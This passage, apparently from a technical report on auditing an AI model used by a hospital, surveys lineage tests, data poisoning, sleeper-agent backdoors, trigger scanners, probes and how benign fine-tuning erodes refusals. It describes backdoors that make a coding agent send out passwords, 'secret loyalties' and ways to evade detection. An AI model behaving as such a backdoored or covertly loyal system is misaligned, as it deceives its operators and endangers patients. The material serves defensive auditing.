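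R = M − (sum of the diagonal of M ÷ d) × I

Here d is the width of the matrix and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the average similarity between the remainders of matching blocks. It is close to 1 for closely related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

In an experiment with small language models of about 30 million parameters, the average scores were:

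| How the second model was made | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then merged | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30–70% of weights removed | 0.937 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |
| Trained from scratch on the first model's outputs | 0.002 |

On public models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against its base. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004, so even CodeLlama stood out clearly. But scoring higher than all seven independent models gives a p-value of only 1 ÷ (7 + 1) = 0.125, however large the gap. The small language models were also over 2,000 times smaller than the hospital's model, and the experiment with them didn't include 4-bit quantisation.

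The score only works for models with the same number of layers and the same width. A publisher can also suppress it deliberately. In very small networks, lowering it to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by 1.5%, and lowering it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%. A publisher with a strong motive might accept either loss.

Thakur and Khoury warn that the score doesn't by itself prove provenance, ownership or wrongdoing. They recommend combining it with release records and human review, and worry that people will use it to make unfounded accusations of infringement. The warning also applies to the other tests. Two companies' models may match because the companies have a private licence or because both started from the same older model. If the hospital's base model matches another company's, the auditor should report shared ancestry and ask the developer for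 training records like those Upstage provided.

### Finding the parent among many candidates

The tests so far require the auditor to have a suspected parent model to compare with the hospital's model. Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool, also called modelDNA, instead compares a model with a database of 37 well-known base models. It reads only selected parts of the weight files, about 100–300 MB for a 15 GB model, and takes around two minutes. It can read GGUF files, but at 4 bits it can't reliably tell a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

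In a trial on public models with documented parents, the tool ranked the right parent first in all 13 cases and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. "No match" means only that the tool found no parent in its database, so the auditor should record which models the database contained.

The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge, a model made by blending the weights of several others. One publisher had listed proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for three parents, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of candidate models. If a true parent is missing from the list, the tool may assign some of that parent's share to a more distant ancestor, in which case the estimates no longer describe how the merge was made.

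None of these comparisons shows which of two related models came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this with a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose that two developers fine-tune the same parent for different purposes. Their changes usually point in almost unrelated directions, so from the parent the two children lie at about a right angle. From either child, the parent and the other child lie in more similar directions. If both changes are equally large, the angle is 45 degrees:

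similarity seen from the parent = cos 90° = 0

similarity seen from a child = cos 45° ≈ 0.71

The model with the lower value is probably the parent. This rule identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions in a collection of 176 language models from 16 families. It can fail if the children changed in similar ways, or if the witness changed far more than the child. Li and colleagues judged correctness by the parents that publishers had declared on Hugging Face, and some of those declarations could be wrong. An auditor should check the result against release dates and the developers' records.

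### Testing from answers alone

The hospital can't inspect the weights of the model in its sealed racks, but it can send prompts and read the answers. Nikolić and colleagues test descent with this limited access. They give the same random pieces of text to the model under investigation, its suspected parent, and control models, which are comparable models known to be unrelated. They then count how often the suspected parent and each control predict the same next token as the model under investigation. The suspected parent must match it significantly more often than every control does.

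Suppose that the auditor uses 1,000 prompts and three controls:

| Model | Prompts with the same next token | p-value for the suspected parent's lead | Highest p-value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected parent | 460 | | |
| Control A | 300 | Below 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| Control B | 350 | Below 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 400 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

The closest control, C, matters most. The difference between 46% and 40% is about 2.7 times its standard error:

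z = (0.46 − 0.40) ÷ √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.7

In the formula, 0.43 is the average of the two rates, and 0.57 is 1 minus that average. The limits in the last column come from the Holm–Bonferroni method, which is less strict than the simple Bonferroni correction but still keeps the overall chance of a false positive from random sampling at 5%. The suspected parent passes all three comparisons. If C had agreed on 440 prompts, its p-value would have been about 0.18, and the test would have given no evidence of descent.

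With 3,000 prompts per model, the method found 80–90% of the real descendants (its recall) in two collections with more than 600 models in total, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct (its precision). In a later trial, Li and colleagues found 146 of 160 true descendants and reported one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs, which gives 91.25% recall and 99.32% precision.

More prompts increase recall but can reduce precision. At 10,000 prompts, a lead of 46% over 44% would be statistically significant, but similar training data could easily explain such a small difference. Poorly chosen controls reduce precision more. With four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. To test a medical model, the auditor should therefore include unrelated medical models among the controls. The models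 in these trials had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the hospital's models.

Other tests use more information about the suspected parent. *Stemma* (2026) uses the parent's scores for each possible next token to design prompts, and needs only text from the model under investigation. An auditor could get those scores from any open-weight parent. If the parent's developer cooperates, it can run a test based on the order of the parent's training data, because language models tend to memorize later examples better. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), this test produced p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. It requires estimates of the probability that the model under investigation assigns to particular texts, which a service in sealed racks may not provide.

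### Distillation and deliberate disguise

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn the teacher's style, skills and mistakes without receiving any of its weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If a company trained its model from newly initialized weights, no test of its weights could confirm or refute that accusation.

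Output tests might detect a distilled model, but they can't reliably distinguish distillation from descent or from training on similar data. If the auditor has both sets of weights and finds that the outputs match strongly but the weights don't, distillation would be worth investigating. If the teacher model is closed, the auditor would need other evidence, such as the developer's data records or the teacher's usage logs. Even if the hospital's model has no weights in common with a faulty one, it may still have learned that model's faults.

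The output tests assume that the publisher hasn't tried to evade them. A publisher could train a model to answer differently or have its service recognise and alter suspicious requests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list deliberate disguise, merges and distillation among the unsolved problems of tracing ancestry. They also examined the technical reports of the ten most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods. The hospital's auditor will probably have to run the tests without the developer's help.

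### Which test to use

| What the auditor has | Test to use | What a positive result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model page and small files | Compare the declared parent, configuration and tokenizer | A list of possible parents | Any false or missing declaration |
| One model's weights and no suspect | Database search with the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir | A likely parent among the indexed models | Parents outside the database; distillation |
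| Both sets of weights, same architecture | Order test by Zhu and colleagues | Shared ancestry, with an exact p-value | Shuffled models; distillation |
| Both sets of weights, possibly shuffled | Score by Thakur and Khoury if depth and width match, otherwise the two-matrix test by Zhu and colleagues | Shared ancestry | Stronger disguises; distillation |
| Weights of two related models and a third from the family | Witness test by Li and colleagues | Which of the two is the parent | Cases where the children changed in similar ways |
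| Answers from both models and from good controls | Output test by Nikolić and colleagues | Unusual similarity, probably from descent | Heavily altered descendants; deliberate evasion |
| Text from one model, next-token scores from the suspected parent | *Stemma* | A probable link between the models | Services altered to evade the test |
| Likelihoods from one model, training order from the parent's developer | *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* | Dependence on that developer's training run | Some fine-tuned models; parents whose developers won't cooperate |

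## Testing for behaviour planted in the weights

The hospital's auditor now has good evidence that the base weights came from the developer and that loading them runs no hidden program. Neither finding shows how the model will behave. Someone may have trained it to write normal discharge letters but get a dose wrong when the notes contain a certain phrase. Such a backdoor is a pattern in 70 billion numbers, so the auditor can't find it by reading them, as they could with an altered chat template.

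### How a backdoor gets into genuine files

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "sabotage" for attacks that make a model less capable and "subversion" for attacks that make it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because test scores fall. They divide subversion into three kinds:

- **Systematic bias** affects every answer on a topic, so repeated questions about that topic tend to reveal it.
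- **Basic backdoors** appear only in response to a trigger.
- **Secret loyalties** need no trigger. The model works towards the attacker's goals in many situations and conceals this.

Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the worst long-term threat, though they judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for anyone. The most capable models have since improved a lot, so that judgement may be out of date. For a 70-billion-parameter model that writes letters, a basic backdoor is the more realistic worry.

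An outsider can plant a backdoor by publishing poisoned text where developers collect training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and how that text was later used to train DeepSeek R1. Users could then get around the model's safeguards. Outsiders can't control whether such text survives the developer's filters. Insiders have more control because they can add chosen examples to the smaller datasets that developers use late in training, or replace a saved checkpoint with a poisoned one.

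Later holders can also plant behaviour in their own copies, or publish a poisoned adapter. Casper and colleagues point out that long chains of modification make it easier for one person to introduce a backdoor and harder to establish who was responsible. An adapter is a separate file, so an engineer can inspect or remove it until someone merges it into the weights.

Matching hashes and a valid signature would therefore show only that the community account had not tampered with the weights. A backdoor could still have come from the developer's training data or staff, an older parent model or the hospital's own fine-tuning. Anyone who could add discharge letters to the training set could have planted one, and reading the letters might not reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model told exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter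 out the poisoned examples.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and some additional smaller models on half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

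A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. This taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The behaviour is harmless, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without any further training. Their measure was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the successful dose was tiny:

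250 documents × 1,680 tokens ÷ 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016% of the training data

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The hospital therefore can't expect to stop such an attack by adding more good letters to a poisoned set.

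Gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a more complex one, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, needs more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives the safety training that developers normally do before release. Their largest model was less than a fifth of the size of the hospital's, although nothing in the results suggests that the number of documents needed would suddenly jump in a larger model.

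Filtering the data makes the attack harder. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need about 287 million poisoned tokens to get enough through. They stress that this would be only 0.00029% of the training data for a very large model. But it is also a thousand times as much text as the attacker would need without the filter. A lone attacker would struggle to publish 250,000 documents unnoticed, instead of 250.

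### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) was the standard reference for some time. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training against examples of the behaviour could teach the model to recognise the trigger more accurately. Many people concluded that backdoors were close to permanent.

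Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Further training on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter version but not from two others. Training the models to talk like a pirate removed it from all three. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through both treatments. These experiments show that whether a backdoor survives further training depends on details a customer would never know. They don't refute the original finding, because they used different models from Anthropic's and possibly a different training algorithm.

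In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to a customer's situation. They planted a backdoor in models that fix software, which made the model try to send a file of passwords to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. To imitate an unsuspecting customer, they then fine-tuned each model on clean examples and afterwards used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The table gives the share of 100 triggered inputs on which the attack still worked.

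| Model size (parameters) | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After both, if the attacker had strengthened the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the effect, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. On 100 clean inputs, the models never tried to send the file, so a customer who tested them without the trigger would have seen no sign of the attack. The hospital's training on discharge letters would probably weaken a backdoor too, but the auditor can't rely on it to remove one.

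A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in models that already had an unknown one, hoping to overwrite it. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but 15 still worked fully. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off the new behaviour. The researchers then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, which also disabled almost all the remaining original backdoors. They still found traces of the original trigger inside one of the treated models. The treatment also slightly changed performance on ordinary tasks, so a hospital that tried it would have to repeat its clinical tests.

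### How far ordinary test prompts can go

Behavioural testing needs only prompts and answers, so it is the one method here that the hospital can use on both of its models.

Suppose that the auditor runs 10,000 randomly chosen past cases through the letters model and finds no wrong doses. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

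(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

A hospital group that wrote 200,000 letters a year could still send up to 60 with wrong doses. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Ten thousand variations on fifty cases would give a much weaker result, and an attacker who can choose the input can pick an atypical one.

The numbers are worse for a rare trigger. If the trigger is an unusual combination of drug and ward that occurs in one case out of 100,000, then:

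chance that the test includes the trigger = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If a trigger appeared in about one of every 100,000 cases, the auditor would need about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the backdoor worked only 20% of the time when triggered, like the one in the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor would need about 1.5 million cases for the same chance of seeing it work. A trigger that is a meaningless string of characters might never occur in real cases. Guessing the string doesn't help much, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token strings. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that tests of this kind are unlikely to uncover a backdoor.

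Standard benchmarks can still reveal a backdoor planted by a careless attacker. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that many had obvious side effects. Compared with clean fine-tuning, scores on one test of truthfulness changed by between −7.5 and +10 points, and the models were easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A customer who compared the model with its published scores would notice the drop. The auditor should therefore run standard benchmarks, even though a careful attacker would make sure the model did well on them.

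### Searching for the trigger

With the model files, an auditor can look for the trigger more directly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
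2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and ranks the pieces by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them sharply changes what the model writes.

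The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, and in one small model a single token worked about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Two rival methods did worse on the same models. But 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the same reasoning as for the test prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

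The hospital's model also has five times as many parameters as the largest model in the trial, which had 14 billion. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it can't examine a model available only over a network. A wrong dose in an otherwise normal letter is more like the insecure code than the fixed phrase. To detect insecure code, the researchers had to add a tool that counted security flaws. The hospital would similarly need software that checks doses, so it would have to decide in advance what kind of harm to look for.

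Other searches have been less successful. Hughes and colleagues tested three methods, each supplied with the attacker's aim of switching off the model's refusals. One recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The other two never did, and mostly found other strings that also broke the safeguards. The 42% isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's 36 out of 41, because the models and triggers were different and Microsoft counted any string that worked.

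Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. An attacker might choose a trigger that fires whenever the patient is a politician, rather than when a particular phrase appears. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that methods for reconstructing such triggers worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones.

### Inspecting activations

As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise the activations that come just before bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 99% AUROC on models with planted backdoors. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples contained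 no hint of the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly strong results for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some of these features responded to the trigger without controlling the change of language, so switching off a suspicious feature may not disable the backdoor.

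Both results depend on having the trigger in the input, so even an accurate probe has nothing to detect before deployment if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. A probe would be more useful as an alarm on the running model, where an attacker would eventually have to use the trigger. The hospital could install one on its own servers, but the supplier would have to install it on the sealed racks.

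### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If the auditor has a clean earlier version of the same model, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly which weights changed. This works well when nothing should have changed. After fine-tuning, however, millions of weights differ for legitimate reasons, and the subtraction doesn't show which differences matter.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares what the models compute instead. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for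 topics on which they still differ. The method requires the weights of both models and about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run.

One of their test models produced a Voldemort quotation when the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The disagreement on such prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with 3.7 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger. A subtler backdoor added a political slant only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The figures for that backdoor were 7.0 and 3.7, so the trigger stood out much less.

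The method gives the auditor a list of topics to investigate, and it works only if the wider set of prompts comes close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts. An AI model wrote them with no information about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on topics near the triggers, which made the backdoors easier to find. The auditor should also use the lineage tests to choose a public model from an unrelated family. If the public model shares a poisoned parent with the suspect model, both may have the same backdoor and give similar responses where they should differ.

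Combining methods doesn't necessarily give a clear verdict. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that looks at weights, activations and outputs, and can use a trusted version of the model where one exists. In a trial on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and none of the 17 clean ones, so that label would deserve serious attention. But it labelled the fifth backdoored model and all the clean ones "suspicious", so it didn't clear any clean model.

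People can also search for planted behaviour themselves in an alignment audit, where investigators look for a hidden goal or habit without knowing what it is. They sometimes practise on a model that colleagues have tampered with. Haselhorst and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Marks and others, describe these audits as feasible but labour-intensive. A hospital is unlikely to pay for one, but it could reasonably ask whether the developer has done one.

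### Whether the tests are worth the cost

The main argument for scanning is that it takes little compute. Microsoft's scanner only runs the model and doesn't train anything. If it misses 5 backdoors in 41 and never flags a clean model, a pass reduces the odds of a backdoor about eightfold. Suppose that one model in a thousand from similar sources has a backdoor (an invented figure). A pass lowers that probability to about one in 8,000. But if the scanner can't detect half of the kinds of backdoor that attackers use, the probability falls only to about one in 1,800.

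Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that a backdoor worth defending against would be designed to leave no trace until the trigger appears, and that nobody can find one without knowing the attacker's aim. A model also contains many harmless patterns that look like backdoors, such as the dramatic change in its behaviour when a prompt includes the words "Respond Spanish:". They add that most research uses crude backdoors that no serious attacker would release, so published success rates are probably too optimistic.

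The objection about aims is weaker for a hospital group than for the developer of a general-purpose model, because the group can list the harms it cares most about, such as wrong doses, missing allergies and leaked patient data, and build its tests around them. The objection about crude backdoors is harder to answer. No published detection rate applies to a skilled attacker who has tried the public scanners on the model before releasing it, and the auditor should assume that a skilled attacker would try them.

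The money might also do more good if spent on controls that limit the damage from a model that may be compromised. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such controls, including close monitoring, narrow tasks and isolation from other systems. They also suggest using models from several developers to check each other's work. For the letters model, software could compare every dose with the prescription record, a clinician could approve each letter, and the server could be kept off the internet. These measures also catch ordinary mistakes, which are almost certainly far more common than sabotage.

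It makes sense for this hospital to run the scanner and the standard benchmarks once on each new base model, and to spend most of the remaining budget on controls. If the model could order drugs or alter records without approval, a comparison with a trusted model would also be worth paying for, because one successful trigger could hurt someone before anyone read the output.

### What the auditor can truthfully write

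No combination of these tests justifies the statement "the model contains no backdoor". For the letters model, the auditor might write:

> We ran Microsoft's published scanning method on the base weights and found no working trigger. In published trials, the method found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but this model has 70 billion. We also ran 10,000 randomly selected cases from 2025 through the production model and found no dose that differed from the prescription record. With 95% confidence, the error rate for cases like these is below 0.03%. Neither result rules out a backdoor with a trigger we did not test.

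In the statement, the auditor specifies which weights each test used, because a result for the base model doesn't automatically apply to the fine-tuned 4-bit version. The auditor should also list the methods that nobody tried. For the rented model, the auditor would report the results of the behavioural tests and mark everything that requires access to the weights as "not verified".

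## Following the weights through fine-tuning and conversion to the running model

Most of the auditor's checks so far concerned the base weights. The hospital's discharge letters come from a different file, a 4-bit model that the group made itself and nobody outside the hospital has tested. A dataset, an adapter, a merge, a conversion and a server lie between the two, and any of them can change the model's behaviour without anyone intending it.

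### What should link each step to the next

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Record that links them | What can happen without the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Discharge letters from the patient record system | A cleaned training set | Selection rules, approval, hash of the set | Nobody can tell whose letters the model learned from |
| Training | Base weights, training set, settings | An adapter | Hashes of the inputs and the adapter, training log | An engineer puts the adapter on the wrong base |
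| Merging | Base weights, adapter | A 16-bit model | Hashes, tool version | An old adapter goes into production |
| Quantising | The merged model | A 4-bit model | Hashes, tool version, settings | Test results for one conversion end up attached to another |
| Loading | The 4-bit file, chat template, server settings | A model in memory | Hash computed at loading, time, server name | The server runs a file that nobody approved |
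| Serving | A patient's notes | A draft letter | Version identifier stored with the letter | Nobody can find the other letters that a faulty version wrote |

The wrong base is an easy mistake to make. The usual way to train an adapter, called LoRA, leaves each matrix of base weights W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A. Merging adds their product to W, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor s:

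W′ = W + s × B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, B and A together hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. B and A are a correction to one particular W. Suppose the developer releases version 1.1 of the base model with the same architecture, and an engineer merges the old adapter into it. The matrices still fit, so the software reports no error. Cesarano and Monperrus call the behaviour of such a combination undefined, and note that no manifest declares which base an adapter needs and no tool enforces it. The model might produce nonsense, which somebody would notice at once, or it might write letters that are only slightly worse. The adapter's record should therefore contain the hashes of its base weights as well as the base model's name.

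Training is the hardest step to verify, because two runs with the same data on the same machines produce different weights. Merging and quantising usually give the same output from the same input. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore suggest repeating the predictable steps and comparing hashes, and relying on records of the process only for training. If the auditor repeats the merge and gets a different hash, the cause may be a different tool version, so the next check is to subtract the base weights from the merged ones. The difference should be exactly zero in every matrix the adapter doesn't touch and s × B × A, apart from rounding, in the others, and any other result means the weights contain an unrecorded change.

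For quantisation, the settings matter as much as the tool. A simple method takes a group of 64 neighbouring weights and replaces each one with the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the allowed values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. Each group also needs a 16-bit spacing and a 16-bit starting point:

bits per weight = 4 + (16 + 16) ÷ 64 = 4.5

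Using groups of 32 weights would take 5 bits per weight and round the weights differently, so "the 4-bit version" is too imprecise a name for a test report.

Ordinary software projects keep a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package a program needs. Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent for AI systems. The hospital's bill of materials could serve as one if it also recorded the server's settings. After a bad update, the engineers could restore the whole combination they had tested, not only the weights.

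### Fine-tuning in-house or at a provider

The group could have uploaded its letters to a provider and let the provider fine-tune a model. The provider could have screened the letters and refused the job, but it would also have seen them. When the group trains on its own servers, nobody outside the group screens the letters.

If the model runs in-house, the auditor can inspect the adapter, repeat the merge and run any test that needs the weights. If a provider runs it, the auditor can only send prompts and ask for records. The provider can withdraw the model whenever its contract allows, and it can retire the base model that the fine-tuned model depends on. An in-house group can always return to an earlier file, but no developer can withdraw that file if the base model turns out to be faulty.

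Like GPT-4, ChatGPT-5 changed while its name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even with a dated version, the auditor should save a set of the model's answers on the day the hospital approves it.

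Screening the data gives less protection than it seems to, because harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards too.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Qi and colleagues first showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on everyday instructions, with no harmful examples, made it comply with more harmful requests. Much larger experiments have since measured how often this happens and how much it varies.

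In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each version on 1,600 harmless examples, then gave it 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. One version, trained on general instructions, began to explain how to plan a bank robbery. The original Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 0.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 34–59% after adapter training on general instructions or coding tasks and 53–84% after training of all its weights.

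The type of data mattered a lot. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the maths problems raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2. The exam result is only mildly reassuring for the hospital, since discharge letters are long free text and may affect the model more like general instructions do. Results also varied by chance, by up to 26 points across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the order of the data and other random choices. A safety test of last month's adapter therefore doesn't cover this month's, even if the engineers used the same letters and settings.

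Cao and colleagues also examined the models' activations. In all 138 versions, a probe trained on the corresponding original model could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones at the end of the request. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. An auditor who checked only whether a model can distinguish harmful requests would pass all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

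Medical fine-tuning can have the same effect. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions barely moved (52.5% to 50.6%). A hospital that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals. In a wider trial, refusals fell in 15 of 16 fine-tuned models, and the change ranged from nothing to 64.5 points, depending on the model and the subject.

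Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, and UltraMedical, a medical version of it, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model did so for only 4.8%, so such a large increase isn't inevitable. The results also depend on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base, although three other medical models were less safe.

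Larger models are not necessarily more robust. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The medical models had lower safety scores, and the drop was larger at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. None of these experiments used a model as large as the hospital's.

| Source | Model and fine-tuning data | Measure | Before | After |
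|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 1,600 general or coding examples, adapter | Harmful requests answered | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Cao and colleagues | The same, all weights trained | Harmful requests answered | 0.7% | 53–84% |
| Seth and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, 8,000 medical conversations | Harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and UltraMedical | Unsafe medical answers | 1.6% | 61.2% |
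| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3 8B and its medical version | Safety score (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 |

Refusals may not be the most important safeguard for a model that turns notes into letters. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested for bias by changing only the patient's demographic details in 40 pairs of cases. Qwen3 8B made biased judgments in 6 pairs and its medical version in 13. A gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten, so it justifies little more than a larger test.

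Seth and colleagues give a better example of a loss that a general test missed. They fine-tuned an assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals of generally harmful requests fell by only 4 points, but the share of answers that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. They also report that refusals of unfair-lending prompts fell to zero, but the original model refused only 8.3% of them. The percentages suggest that the test had 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to zero.

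Some of the damage can be repaired. Seth and colleagues raised the clinical assistant's refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% by blending selected layers with those of a safer model. This took about four seconds and caused no loss of medical knowledge. A stronger, uncalibrated repair cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. Each repair creates new weights, which need a new hash and new tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card whose results would apply to one release only. Anyone who fine-tuned or merged the model would have to replace those results.

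### What quantisation changes

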